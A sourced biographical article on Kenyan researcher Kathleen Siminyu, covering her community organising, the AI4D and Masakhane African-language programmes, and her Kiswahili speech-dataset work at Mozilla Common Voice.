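# Kathleen Siminyu: the career and work of a Kenyan researcher on African-language AI

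## How did Kathleen Siminyu come to work on African languages?

Kathleen Siminyu is a Kenyan researcher who builds datasets and software tools for African languages. She also helps run communities across the continent for researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn tasks from examples. She came to the field from a job at a Nairobi company, without formal training in data science, and learned much of it in groups she was helping to organise. MIT Technology Review's *Kathleen Siminyu* (2022) put her on its list of innovators under 35 when she was 28. In November 2025, the page *Kathleen Siminyu* on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), an independent research body, listed her as a researcher there.

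Siminyu works in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that makes software handle human language. Email programs use it to suggest the end of a half-written sentence. NLP also includes machine translation, the automatic translation of text from one language to another, as in Google Translate, and speech recognition, the automatic conversion of speech into text, as in Zoom captions. These programs learn from examples, such as recordings paired with transcripts or sentences paired with their translations, so they work well only in languages for which someone has collected enough examples. A low-resource language is one with little digital text, speech or software to build tools from, however many people speak it. Kiswahili, also called Swahili, is an example. Siminyu has cited estimates of 50 million to over 200 million speakers, yet the Mozilla Foundation (2021), announcing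 a fellowship for her, noted that Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google Home did not support any native African language.

### School and university

Siminyu learned Kiswahili mainly as a classroom subject. In a post for the Mozilla Foundation, where she worked at the time, she recalled being fluent in English from her first years at school and rarely speaking Kiswahili outside lessons. As national examinations approached, her school set aside a day for speaking it. In primary school she once won the Kiswahili prize, which meant reading her essay aloud to the whole school. She struggled with the subject in secondary school, which she blamed on lack of practice, and the language still felt foreign to her as an adult. She dedicated the post to the teacher who had kept her from giving up.

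She wrote that most Kenyans are likewise more proficient in foreign languages, because universities and workplaces use them. In *AI in Africa*, a February 2022 episode of the Practical AI podcast, she said that Kenyan parents would rather see their children improve their English, since it can get them a job in any office, while their mother tongue is useful only at home or nearby. This helps explain how a language with a thriving community of speakers can still be low-resource. People speak it every day but do little of their formal or digital business in it.

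Languages played no part in Siminyu's choice of degree. She had expected to become a doctor, as she told the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *How Kathleen Siminyu created Kenya’s go-to space for Women in Machine Learning* (2019). When she decided against medicine, she already had the mathematics and physics that computer science required. She studied mathematics and computer science at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology, a public university in Kenya, and began programming only in her third year. Four of the 55 students in her class were women. When the four tried to form a group for a programming project, the lecturer refused, saying that women in such groups usually ended up writing the documentation. The lecturer told them to spread out so that the men could do the work for them.

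She thought little of the teaching at university and has said that the social side kept her going. She says she learned to code through the Intel Student Partners programme, in which Intel trained small teams of students who then taught others at campus events. In her final year she also worked part-time as a web developer.

Siminyu discovered data science through her final-year project. Mathematics had been the harder half of her degree, and after the work she had put into it, she wanted a project that would use it as much as computer science. Data science, the use of statistics and programming to draw conclusions from data, let her do that. She took free online courses on edX and Coursera to complete the project, and by the end she wanted a job in the field. She added the project to her portfolio, which helped because, as she told HapaKenya in *Kathleen Siminyu, a machine learning fellow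 at Mozilla on what it takes* in August 2022, she was not a trained data scientist.

### Africa's Talking

Her first job was at Africa's Talking, a telecommunications company in Nairobi whose products included text messaging and payments. In All Tech Is Human's *Mozilla's 2024 Rise25 Honoree Interview*, she described her first data science role as an internship she found through Nairobi's developer communities. She did not name the employer, but it was most likely Africa's Talking.

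Siminyu probably worked at Africa's Talking from roughly 2016 to 2019, though no source gives exact dates. She has written that she spent three years there. She was already in her first data science job when she helped start a women's group that has held meetups since September 2016. She was still with the company in April 2019, when Artificial Intelligence for Development (AI4D), a research funding programme, filmed *Kathleen Siminyu from Africa’s Talking on women in African AI* (2019) at a workshop in Nairobi. By the time AI4D posted the interview that September, she had a job with the programme.

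At first she reported figures such as how much airtime the company had sold, which was closer to bookkeeping than to data science. She then automated most of this reporting, which left her time for data engineering, or building systems that collect data and put it in usable form. The team was small, and she did an analyst's and an engineer's tasks alongside her own, according to her profile in WiMLDS's *The Nairobi-Kenya Team*. She learned what the company needed her to know. When the payments product needed a risk model, for example, she taught herself about risk and about anomaly detection, which means finding records that do not fit the usual pattern.

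She rose quickly, at least in title. Techweez (2018), a Kenyan technology news site, called her Head of Data Science in July 2018, as did Kunene (2018) in *Machine Learning and Data Science Redefining the African Continent*, a feature on the same site that August. It is unclear how many people she managed, and in the April 2019 interview she introduced herself simply as a data scientist. She told Kunene that she had sometimes felt out of her depth in engineering meetings at the company. Seeing other women there handle the same work helped her attribute her trouble to inexperience. Without them, she might have concluded that women could not keep up.

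### Nairobi Women in Machine Learning and Data Science

Siminyu had learned to code by running a student community, so when she found herself underqualified at work, she looked for another community. Nairobi had none for data science and machine learning. She and a colleague who was also looking contacted Women in Machine Learning and Data Science (WiMLDS), which had chapters in several cities and offered to support them if they started a chapter in Nairobi.

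Accounts differ slightly on who founded the chapter. Techweez credits Muthoni Wanyoike, who was then new to data science and working on the Kenyan government's open data initiative, and describes Siminyu as a co-organiser. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute calls Siminyu a co-founder. Siminyu did not name her colleague in that interview, but if she meant Wanyoike, the two accounts agree. "Co-founder" seems a reasonable description either way. Others soon shared the work, including Mariam Haji, a designer at Africa's Talking who helped members with the programming language Python.

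Siminyu told HapaKenya that very few African institutions offered degrees in data science or artificial intelligence, and that grassroots communities were training people instead. She called herself a product of those communities. The Nairobi chapter, one of these communities, had held more than 23 meetups by July 2018, with partners that included Google, Africa's Talking and Moringa School, a Nairobi coding school. It offered courses in data science, a quarterly series on TensorFlow (Google's machine-learning library) and conversations with practitioners abroad, such as Sara Hooker, then at Google Brain. The group's Meetup page, *Nairobi Women in Machine Learning Data Science*, lists 44 past events.

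At first the organisers held monthly meetups where someone presented an impressive project from work, but attendance was erratic. Siminyu concluded that people wanted to build technical skills and could not do so if every session was about something different. So the group added quarterly study cohorts, in which members worked through a free online course or a book together and checked on each other's progress. It also ran hackathons, where a company supplied data and a problem for members to work on. By August 2019 it was trying shared open-source projects as well.

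The early audience at a women's meetup was mostly men, so the organisers asked people why. According to Siminyu, both men and women found some of the material too hard, but the men took that as a reason to return, while the women tended to leave and take a course first. They meant to come back once they could follow the material, but some never did. The organisers responded by telling women that they didn't need to be experts to attend. These were impressions from conversations, not survey results, though Siminyu described the same pattern to Kunene in 2018 and to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute a year later. Techweez reported that women made up as much as 75% of participants in the beginner and intermediate courses.

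Siminyu spoke most fully about women in African AI in that August 2019 interview. She said that women were sometimes less assertive and needed an extra push to believe that they could do the work. She also said that data science events in Nairobi drew an unusually high share of women, which she attributed directly to the group's existence. She may well be right, but she offered no comparison with other cities, and attendance at events doesn't show whether women were getting jobs. She had drawn that distinction herself in 2018, when Kunene put the local community at close to half women but noted that there were fewer at higher levels of the technology industry. Siminyu said then that she wanted to see whether the group's work with beginners would show in the job market within a couple of years. Her evidence in 2019 was individual cases of women who had done a four-month programme with the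 group, left their jobs and found work in data science.

Siminyu said in the interview that nobody was paid, that the founders' high standards made it hard for them to delegate, and that her fellow founder had quit the week before. She was thinking about stepping back too, and WiMLDS now lists her among the chapter's former organisers.

### Why language

Through her work on the SMS product, Siminyu noticed how poorly software served the languages that Kenyans speak. In the podcast she said that digital tools for African languages were badly lacking compared with those for English. In 2019 she had given language detection, which identifies the language a text is written in, as an example of what the messaging product might need from her. A company that wants to process customers' messages automatically has to identify their language before it can do much else with them.

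By April 2019 she had a broader argument for the work, which she set out in the AI4D interview. She said the average African lives in a village and uses a mother tongue in daily life. This person may be unable to read but can speak, understand and think. In her view, they are shut out of the digital economy only because the technology does not work in the languages they know. Siri could already answer spoken questions, and she argued that applying the same technology to African languages could lead to services in healthcare, education and agriculture.

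Her point about exclusion is persuasive, and it explains why she later put so much effort into speech technology, which people who cannot read can still use. Her claim that the technology existed and only needed applying was too optimistic, because it existed only for languages with plenty of data. In 2022 she told the podcast's hosts that many African-language projects unfortunately had to begin by creating a dataset. She also did not always put language first. In 2018 she told Kunene that nobody could hope to democratise machine learning on the continent while good education, clean water and healthcare remained luxuries.

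Siminyu was still deciding on a field in her 2019 interviews, though her later ones make the path from text messages to NLP sound fairly direct. She called NLP her "pet project" that April, and in August said she was "starting to think" that it might be her field, with a focus on tools and resources for African languages. She was also interested in robotics. She had found that a job in industry let her learn only what the business needed next, and she wanted a more systematic education, so she planned a master's at the Georgia Institute of Technology in the United States. The Next Einstein Forum's *Kathleen Siminyu* (2020), a speaker profile from February 2020, lists her as enrolled in its online master's in computer science, with a specialisation in computational perception and robotics. A speech recognition paper from April 2021, Siminyu, Li and colleagues' *Phoneme Recognition through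 Fine Tuning of Phonetic Representations* (2021), still gives Georgia Tech as her affiliation. Both sources establish that she enrolled, but not that she completed the degree.

She also left industry because it had little use for the African-language tools she wanted to build. She told HapaKenya that she came to see the need for such tools and realised that an IT job was not the place to pursue them. As she said on the podcast, companies developing products for markets that can pay had not focused on these languages. Research offered more room for this work. In August 2019 she was taking up a part-time role coordinating a network of African AI researchers for AI4D. Around the same time she came across Masakhane, a new volunteer community of researchers working on NLP for African languages. "They were doing exactly what I wanted to do," she recalled.

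## What has she done in AI4D Africa, the Deep Learning Indaba and Masakhane?

In 2017, two years before she joined AI4D and Masakhane, Siminyu attended the first Deep Learning Indaba summer school, in South Africa. The Indaba is a pan-African machine learning organisation, and the summer school is its main annual event. She told Practical AI that she got talking to the organisers afterwards, and they realised that Nairobi had a machine learning community because of the women's meetups she was running. She helped them organise the second summer school as preparation for the third, which Nairobi hosted in 2019. It is unclear which parts she organised. By November 2025 she was a trustee of the Indaba, according to her DAIR profile.

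### AI4D Africa

Siminyu was the regional coordinator of AI4D Africa for the programme's first two years. Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which backs the programme, had money for African research, and her job was largely to find communities that could use it.

The best-documented result is the AI4D African Language Program, which gave prizes and grants to people who built datasets for African languages. Siminyu is the first author of both papers about it. The earlier paper, *AI4D – African Language Dataset Challenge* (2020), covers the program's opening stage. She wrote it with Sackey Freshia of Jomo Kenyatta University, where Siminyu had studied; Jade Abbott of the software company Retro Rabbit; and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria.

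That stage was a call for datasets, run as an open contest. Judges assessed each dataset together with its datasheet, a document explaining why and how its makers had created it. Two rounds brought in 52 submissions in 15 languages, and 13 won prizes. Good entries tended to come from teams that already knew some NLP research. Teams that combined computer scientists with translators and linguists also did well at capturing the nuances of a language. Judging entries monthly turned out to be a mistake because teams sent in several unrelated datasets when the organisers would have preferred one large one, as Siminyu, Kalipe and colleagues (2021) explain in *AI4D – African Language Program*.

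The organisers therefore invited nine of the top teams to a fellowship lasting three to four months. Each team received a research grant, mentoring and time to work out how large its dataset should be and what task it should serve. The programme reported at least nine open datasets:

| Task | What software can learn from the data | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | To translate text | Ewe, Fongbe, Yoruba, Luganda, Twi and the 11 languages then official in South Africa |
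| Text-to-speech | To read text aloud | Wolof |
| Sentiment analysis | To tell positive messages from negative ones | Tunisian Arabizi (Tunisian Arabic in Latin letters) |
| Keyword spotting | To pick out chosen words in speech | Luganda |
| Document classification | To sort news articles by topic | Chichewa and Kiswahili |

In the last stage, the programme used the datasets for competitions on Zindi, an African data science site. Entrants trained models on one part of the data, and the site scored them on another. The best scores gave later researchers a baseline. A contest to sort Tunisian social media posts by sentiment drew 733 people, and the best model classified 95% correctly. Speech recognition was harder to enter, and of the 204 people who signed up for the Wolof contest, only 19 had reached the leaderboard when the paper came out in April 2021.

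Problems outside machine learning caused many of the fellows' delays. Many African languages have no standard spelling, so teams worked with university language departments and bodies such as the Ewe Academy in Togo to make their texts consistent. Many publishers could not be reached online for permission to use their writing, and those that teams reached were often slow to grant it. Some people who held useful data grew suspicious when researchers suddenly wanted it. For text-to-speech, one actor has to make all the recordings, so a team sometimes had to start again when its actor dropped out. Siminyu and colleagues attributed actors leaving largely to the low pay they could offer.

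The programme was good value for getting first datasets built, but it was too short and too small to take them much further. Siminyu and colleagues asked for more money to turn the datasets into basic products, so few or no such products probably existed by then.

### Masakhane and its notebook

Abbott and Laura Martinus, another machine translation researcher, founded Masakhane at the Nairobi summer school in 2019. They had come to present their results from training translation models for several South African languages. They also brought a notebook, a document of working code that others could run in a web browser and adapt to their own languages. Siminyu joined the community and became one of its organisers.

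The notebook took its sentence pairs from JW300, a collection of religious texts that the Jehovah's Witnesses had translated for their missionary work. A newcomer only had to enter a language's code, such as "sw" for Kiswahili. The notebook then trained a model on that language's pairs and scored it on sentences it had not seen. This took an hour or two and could run on Google's free Colab service. Few researchers had published results for these languages, so a beginner's score was often a language's first benchmark, a published result for others to improve on.

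Siminyu used the notebook to train models for Kenyan languages. When she got stuck, she could usually find Julia Kreutzer, a Google Translate researcher, on the community's Slack channels. Kreutzer was lead author of Joey NMT, the translation toolkit that Masakhane's tutorials used. Siminyu estimated that Kreutzer attended 90% of Masakhane's activities.

Siminyu thinks the notebook caught on partly because of where the founders presented it. Many people at the summer school had learned the basics at the two earlier ones and were looking for a field to specialise in. She also credits Abbott's energy, and said Masakhane would not be what it is without it. Beginners could help immediately, because anyone who spoke two languages could label text or check a translation while learning the rest. By early 2022 the Slack group had 1,304 members, though that figure doesn't show how many were active.

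Relying on religious text skewed the models' translations, a problem Siminyu called "biblification". She recalled that the models kept translating one word as "canon" because that word was common in the training data, though rare in conversation.

Masakhane's members measured how far the models fell short on other kinds of text. Siminyu, Abbott, Martinus and Kreutzer co-wrote the resulting paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto, Marivate and colleagues, 2020). Eleven volunteers corrected the models' translations of TED talks and of a COVID-19 survey, often with help from family or friends. The team compared the models' output with the corrected versions using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely two translations match.

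The Igbo model scored 35 on JW300 but only 12 on the survey, and the Nigerian Pidgin model's score fell from 23 to 3. The models were probably even worse than these scores suggest, because the test was lenient in that people who correct a translation tend to keep much of its wording. Yoruba and Kiswahili were exceptions. The Kiswahili model scored 49 on JW300 and 60 on the TED talks, and it had more training data than the models for the other eight languages tested.

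Masakhane then lost access to JW300, which researchers had scraped from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. After Masakhane had used the dataset for a year or two, the Jehovah's Witnesses organisation took it offline, saying it had not known about the dataset and had never given permission. In early 2022 Siminyu said Masakhane had spent months asking the organisation to make the data open anyway and was still waiting for an answer.

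### The 2020 participatory paper

Nekoto and colleagues also argued in the paper for a different way of doing research. Machine translation needs people to write texts, translate them, choose which ones to use, build the models and check the output. They wrote that in work on low-resource languages, the people doing these jobs often don't speak the language, so they can't tell when the data or the translations are wrong. Masakhane therefore set no entry requirements and let people move between roles. One useful contact, a translator in South Africa's parliament, helped a member obtain parliamentary texts that were public but hard to extract. By 2020 the community had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries.

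The paper contains 46 benchmarks. The abstract's count of "over 30" languages is safer than the text's figure of 39 African languages as targets for translation from English. The results table has 41 such entries but only 33 different languages, because eight appear twice with different training data or models.

The author list begins with the mathematical symbol ∀, meaning "for all", which stands for the whole community. The 48 names after it, one of which seems to appear twice, include university and company researchers, someone from South Africa's parliament and several people with no institution. The paper gives no rule for who counts as an author, but it describes members without scientific training as making "a unique scientific contribution". In many other projects, native speakers supply the data and researchers elsewhere write the paper. Siminyu has urged researchers from outside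 Africa to avoid this by hiring native speakers who are also junior researchers, then including them in the analysis.

Speakers deserve this credit because they did much of the work and could judge the results. It is less clear whether the approach produced better translation models, because the paper measures success mainly by the number and variety of participants, languages and outputs, and doesn't compare Masakhane with a conventional project.

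### The Hub and the money

Masakhane relied mostly on volunteers until about the start of 2022, when it registered as the Masakhane Research Foundation. Siminyu was pleased, because a legal entity could receive grants in its own name, but she worried about how money would change a group that depended on no one person. Anyone could chair the weekly meeting by following a template, and members started projects without waiting for approval. One member who wanted to work on named entity recognition, which finds the names of people and places in text, recruited others and produced a paper for a leading conference. Once there was money, someone would have to decide which projects got it, and Siminyu feared that this would stifle members' initiative.

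She also hoped that Masakhane, with its new foundation, would become as good at helping members build companies as it already was at helping them into research degrees. The company Lelapa AI now lists both Abbott and Marivate on its staff page, *The Team*, but that doesn't show that Masakhane has built a route for beginners to start companies.

Her worry was tested in 2025, when the foundation set up the much larger Masakhane African Languages Hub while she chaired its board. That February, Cheney (2025) reported in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* that the Gates Foundation and donors from Germany, Britain and Canada were pledging $10 million and were in talks with Masakhane about making it a hub for the research.

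The Sierra Leone Telegraph's *Masakhane Hub announces funding to bridge the AI gap* (2026) names four funders: the Gates Foundation, Google's charitable arm Google.org, IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The Gates Foundation's *Masakhane Research Foundation* (2025) lists a grant of $4,998,785 over 40 months. Google.org is giving $3 million, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*, which brings the two grants to about $8 million. The other two funders' amounts and the Hub's total budget are unclear. For comparison, a Gates Foundation official told Cheney that covering about 40 African languages would cost $50 million over four years.

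The Masakhane African Languages Hub listed Siminyu as the foundation's board chair on its website in October 2025. It is unclear whether she still held the post in late 2026. Chenai Chair, who leads the Hub, previously worked on African languages at the Mozilla Foundation, where Siminyu had been a fellow.

The Hub's stated goal is to "empower" one billion Africans by 2029 with AI tools suited to local needs. Its most visible result by late 2026 was LINGUA Africa, a round of grants it ran with the Gates Foundation, Google.org and Microsoft's AI for Good Lab. Projects could receive up to $250,000 in cash and $400,000 in computing credits, iAfrica reported. The round drew more than 800 applications from 64 countries, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The Hub announced 26 winners at the 2026 Indaba in Lagos. One is building Tanzania's first substantial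 dataset for Tanzanian Sign Language, and another is adapting speech technology to four Hausa dialects. The projects cover more than 50 languages, dialects and sign languages, according to Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call*. They have funding, but it is too early to judge the datasets and tools they will produce.

Siminyu was right that money would require someone to make central decisions. Anyone could run a Masakhane meeting, but the Hub has a director and managers for programmes, grants and finance. The Masakhane Research Foundation also advertised, in *Open Positions*, for an officer to assist the Hub's director and the board chair. Donors seem to have had a say in choosing projects too, since Microsoft thanked the Gates Foundation and Google.org, along with Masakhane, for their help throughout the selection.

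But the Hub also funds projects that other organisations designed themselves, and 21 of the 26 winners have a base in Africa. Two of its staff, Gwadabe and Taban, write in *From Data to Impact* that the Hub provides tools and funds pilots so that communities can create and own their datasets. This could spread leadership more widely, although some winners, such as the World Health Organization and World Food Program USA, are not grassroots groups.

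In a February 2026 interview, *Linguistic Diversity* (2026), Chenai Chair raised a related concern about the wider rush to fund African languages. She advised people to "follow the money" and asked whether newcomers were displacing those who had always done the work. She presented the Hub as an example of a community-led approach and was not criticising it.

My best reading of this evidence would be premature without knowing what Masakhane's volunteers now do.

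### The African Union and awards

While at Mozilla, Siminyu also sat on a committee that the African Union had formed to develop an AI strategy for the continent, according to her speaker profile for an MIT Technology Review event. The African Union's Executive Council endorsed a Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2024, but it is unclear how much of the committee's work went into it.

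MIT Technology Review named her to its 2022 list, though its page about her wrongly gives her country of origin as the United States. In 2023 the Project Management Institute, a professional association, honoured her as a young leader and noted her work with the African Union Development Agency on a plan to expand the use of AI in Africa. Mozilla chose her for its Rise25 awards in 2024, a less independent endorsement than the others because she had been a Mozilla fellow.

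## What language research has she produced, including at Mozilla?

Siminyu's research began with translation and moved on to speech. She told HapaKenya in August 2022 that she had trained translation models for Kenyan languages including Kamba, Kikuyu and Luo. She gave no scores in that interview, so it is unclear how well the models worked.

She had noticed that such models usually pair a Kenyan language with English, and she was thinking of using Kiswahili instead because so many people speak it. Someone who speaks Kamba and Kiswahili but little English could then help make the data, and translation between the two may be easier because they are related Bantu languages. But far more text is available in English. Siminyu described this as a future plan, and none of the papers under her name in the ACL Anthology, an archive of NLP research, reports such a model.

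### Recognising the sounds of Luhya

Her first speech research was on Luhya, a cluster of about 25 Bantu languages in western Kenya and eastern Uganda. Her 2021 paper on phoneme recognition covers two of them, Bukusu and Saamia. Bukusu has more than a million speakers in Kenya, judging by the size of the community, while the Saamia community numbers about 85,000 in Kenya and 279,000 in Uganda. Siminyu wrote the paper with Xinjian Li, David Mortensen and Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University, Antonios Anastasopoulos of George Mason University and Michael Marlo, a linguist at the University of Missouri.

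A phoneme is a sound that can distinguish one word from another in a particular language. In English, "l" and "r" are separate phonemes because swapping them turns "light" into "right". A phone is a sound as someone physically makes it. The "p" in "pin" comes with a puff of air and the "p" in "spin" does not, so they are two phones, but they are one phoneme in English. Working with sounds made sense for Luhya because it has no agreed spelling across all its varieties. However, the output is a string of phonetic symbols, not a readable transcript.

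The team started with Allosaurus, a model that Li and others had already trained on many languages. The first part of the model estimates which phones a recording contains, from an inventory meant to cover most of the world's languages. The second part converts those phones into the phonemes of a language the model was trained on. Allosaurus had not been trained on Bukusu or Saamia, so the team worked with the phones directly. They first restricted the model to phones that occur in the language, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on a small set of transcribed recordings.

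They had 3.7 hours of single Bukusu words from a dictionary that Marlo was compiling, and 18.2 hours of New Testament readings in Saamia. They also tested East Tusom, an endangered language spoken mostly in India, with 55 minutes of recordings. The table gives the phone error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra phones per hundred phones in the correct transcript.

| Version of the model | Bukusu | Saamia | East Tusom |
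|---|---|---|---|
| Original Allosaurus | 72.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 |
| Restricted to the language's phones | 52.5 | 37.4 | 56.7 |
| Fine-tuned on 100 recordings | 41.2 | 15.5 | 44.8 |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 recordings | 17.3 | 11.7 | 34.6 |
| Fine-tuned on all training recordings | 5.2 | 9.2 | 33.1 |

Fine-tuning on a hundred recordings helped most with Saamia, probably because each Saamia recording was about a sentence long, while each Bukusu recording was one word. Much of the improvement came from long vowels, which the original model had repeatedly misidentified as short. Siminyu and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned models overcorrected and detected some long vowels that weren't there.

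The 5.2% for Bukusu may overstate the model's accuracy. The dictionary recordings often contain the same word several times, and the paper does not mention keeping those repeats together when dividing the data. The model may therefore have been tested on words that were also in its training data. The Saamia result is still good evidence that a little data can help a lot when a model has already been trained on the sounds of other languages. Full speech recognition, which has to produce words, remained future work.

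### The Mozilla fellowship

In 2021 Siminyu joined the Mozilla Foundation as a machine learning fellow to help build a Kiswahili dataset on Common Voice, Mozilla's platform where volunteers record and check sentences to make open speech datasets. The Gates Foundation, the German development agency GIZ and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office provided $3.4 million for the work, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Announcing Partnership to Grow Kiswahili Data Set*. She was still a fellow in September 2023, when she described the work in a WiDS Worldwide talk, *Community Building Activities for Kiswahili Automatic Speech Recognition*.

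Two community fellows worked with her. Britone Mwasaru had been director of technology at Swahilipot Hub, a technology and arts centre in Mombasa. Rebecca Ryakitimbo was a voice technology researcher in Arusha, Tanzania. Chenai Chair, now head of the Masakhane Hub, advised the project.

Siminyu began by approaching language boards, university departments and groups already working in Kiswahili. She told Practical AI that her team had the technical skills but was entering a field where others had spent years building language communities, and she wanted to be sensitive to that. The project also needed text for volunteers to read, which these organisations might be able to give or help produce. The Mozilla Foundation reported that after three months the project had two hours of speech from just over 40 people.

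### From text to checked recordings

Siminyu, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tolerance of Repetition Before Performance Degradation*, describe how Common Voice turns text into a dataset:

1. Contributors supply sentences. The text has to be in the public domain, or its owner has to sign a waiver, because Mozilla releases the whole dataset under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone use a work for any purpose without conditions.
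2. Volunteers check that each sentence is correct and easy to read aloud. They reject digits and abbreviations, which people may pronounce in different ways. A sentence needs two votes to go forward.
3. Volunteers record themselves reading the sentences one at a time. The platform offers them unrecorded sentences first, then goes through the list again.
4. Other volunteers listen and vote on whether each recording matches its text. A recording with two votes in favour counts as validated.

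Usable text was hard to find, so the fellows partnered with Hekaya Arts Initiative, a writers' collective in Mombasa, on writing competitions whose entries went into the dataset. These entries make up 31,752 of the approved sentences, or almost 24%, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026).

Even so, recordings came in faster than new sentences, and some of the earliest sentences were recorded as many as 30 times. Volunteers also preferred making recordings to reviewing them. In the release that Siminyu and her colleagues studied, volunteers had reviewed only 48% of the recordings, leaving about 400 validated hours out of 1,081. Public events brought in more help. In February 2023, the fellows invited Kiswahili speakers, voice technologists and data scientists to a two-day festival in Mombasa, as Abuya (2023) reported in *KES 100K Up for Grabs at Mozilla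 Common Voice's Kiswahili Festival*.

A model trained too often on the same few sentences may memorize them and do badly on new ones, so it was unclear whether developers should use all the recordings of the repeated sentences or discard most of them. Siminyu tested this with Ryakitimbo, Mwasaru, Chair and Kathy Reid of the Australian National University by training models on up to one, two, four, eight and sixteen recordings of each sentence. No speaker or sentence appeared in both the training and the test data. Errors fell steadily as the limit increased to eight recordings, then rose at sixteen.

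The team called eight the best number, but the evidence for that upper limit is weak. Going from eight to sixteen added only 0.6 hours of audio, and listeners had split their votes on many of the extra recordings. The rise could be due to poor recordings as easily as to repetition.

They also tried altering some of the repeats to make the data more varied. Silencing random moments cut the rate of wrong characters by 4.2% at best, from about 9.8% to 9.4%. Lowering the pitch in a quarter of the data more than tripled the error rate, probably because the voices became unintelligible.

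Developers have since moved from these models to larger ones that are first trained on many languages, but the advice to keep repeats is still useful. The ready-made training and test files in the March 2026 release contain only about a quarter of the validated recordings, so developers who build their own can use far more.

### Recruiting women

Speech recognition tends to make more mistakes with women's voices. Siminyu thought this was probably because fewer women contribute to the datasets. In late 2021, Rebecca Ryakitimbo wrote a Gender Action Plan for the Common Voice project, with help from Siminyu and others. It set targets for recruiting contributors, collecting data, building models and choosing what to use them for, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *How Mozilla's Rebecca Ryakitimbo and the Common Voice team are pushing for equality online*.

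Ryakitimbo said that women in the region often had less internet access than men and struggled to afford mobile data. The team held a session for the Arusha Women School of Internet Governance. It also planned workshops on voice technology and a "feminist write-a-thon", where participants would write sentences for others to record.

The Kiswahili dataset now has a good gender balance. In the March 2026 release, women made 52% of the recordings whose speakers gave a gender, and equal numbers of women and men gave one, though 29% of all the Kiswahili recordings list no gender. The plan probably helped. By contrast, Ryakitimbo noted in 2021 that men outnumbered women among contributors to the English dataset.

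The project was much less successful at recruiting speakers of different ages. People in their twenties made 72% of the recordings whose speakers gave an age. Only 25 contributors said they were 40 or older, and none said they were over 70. This gap matters because, as Siminyu's team knew, speech recognition also tends to work less well for older people.

### The dialect problem

Siminyu could always hear whether a Kiswahili speaker came from Kenya, Tanzania or the Democratic Republic of Congo, but she had not known how much finer the distinctions were for mother-tongue speakers. They can tell which part of the East African coast a speaker is from, and they regard everyone from inland, including her, as "off-country" speakers.

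Between September and November 2021 the project asked linguists and language experts which differences mattered. They identified dialects and accents, and also taught the team the history of Standard Kiswahili. This version, used in schoolbooks, comes from Kiunguja, one of more than 23 known dialects. A colonial language committee chose Kiunguja in 1930 without involving native speakers. German missionaries had favoured dialects from around Mombasa, Pate and Tanga, where they worked, while English missionaries had favoured the one they knew from Zanzibar. Europeans then wrote and approved the textbooks, and the standard drifted away from the Kiunguja that people actually spoke, as the Mozilla Foundation recounts.

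*Corpus Development of Kiswahili Speech Recognition Test and Evaluation sets* (Siminyu, Amran et al., 2022) describes this work and the resulting test data. Siminyu's co-authors included Kibibi Mohamed Amran, Abdulrahman Ndegwa Karatu, Mnata Resani, Mwimbi Makobo Junior, Ryakitimbo and Mwasaru. The project made separate sets for six dialects (Kiunguja, Kibajuni, Kimakunduchi, Kimvita, Kipemba and Kitumbatu) and for the Kiswahili of inland Tanzania. The sets were mainly meant to measure how well a model served each group of speakers, though developers could also use such sets to adapt a model to a region.

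An invented example shows why that requires separate sets. Suppose a test contains 9,000 words of standard Kiswahili and 1,000 words of Kimvita, the dialect of Mombasa. A model gets 900 of the standard words and 600 of the Kimvita words wrong. Its overall error rate of 15% looks tolerable, but its error rate on Kimvita is 60%. An updated version then gets 630 standard words and 700 Kimvita words wrong. The overall error rate falls to 13.3%, and only a separate Kimvita score would show that the model has become worse for people in Mombasa, with an error rate of 70% on their dialect.

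Collecting dialect text was harder than planned. In a talk in Linz, Austria, described in O' Nascimento's *Reclaiming AI for Africa*, Siminyu explained that native speakers who had learned standard Kiswahili at school found it unnatural to write in their own dialects. This is a serious problem for a platform where every recording starts with a written sentence. Recording unscripted speech, which Common Voice now collects separately, would avoid part of the problem, but someone would still have to decide how to write down what people said.

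The dialects are also hard to find in the public dataset. Only 7% of the recordings in the March 2026 release are labelled with a variety of Kiswahili. Kimvita has 15 recordings by two people, and the other five dialects are not listed, although unlabelled recordings may include some of them. Siminyu and her colleagues excluded the dialect sets from the data for their 2025 experiments and left testing on them for future work, so her published research has not yet shown how large the gap between dialects is.

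Other researchers have taken up the broader problem. *AfriBED* (2026) presents a dataset for measuring bias in speech recognition for low-resource African languages.

### The farming and finance models

As part of her fellowship, Siminyu was also to build transcription models for farming and finance, so that people could get information such as crop prices by speaking. The team surveyed and interviewed farmers, developers and feminist organisations to find out what would be useful.

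It is unclear whether a finished model reached users. Mozilla's profile credits her with having "supported" models in both fields, but doesn't name any or give results. The clearest evidence of work in these fields is in the dataset, which includes 4,570 sentences from a set on agriculture and 1,627 from one on livestock diseases, together less than 5% of the approved text. It has no set labelled as finance.

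In 2022, Mozilla also gave one of its Common Voice awards to Duniacom Group for a proposed Kiswahili text and voice service that would offer farming advice and financial services to smallholders in Tanzania, according to Techweez (2022).

### Kiswahili and the smaller languages

By March 2026 the Kiswahili dataset had 730,187 recordings by 1,518 people, totaling 1,064 hours, of which volunteers had validated 392. Growth has nearly stopped, with only about 5,000 more recordings than in Mozilla Common Voice's *Common Voice Scripted Speech 23.0*, from September 2025. Volunteers have yet to accept or reject just over half of the recordings. Across all languages in Common Voice's scripted collection, that share was about a quarter in June 2026, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live*.

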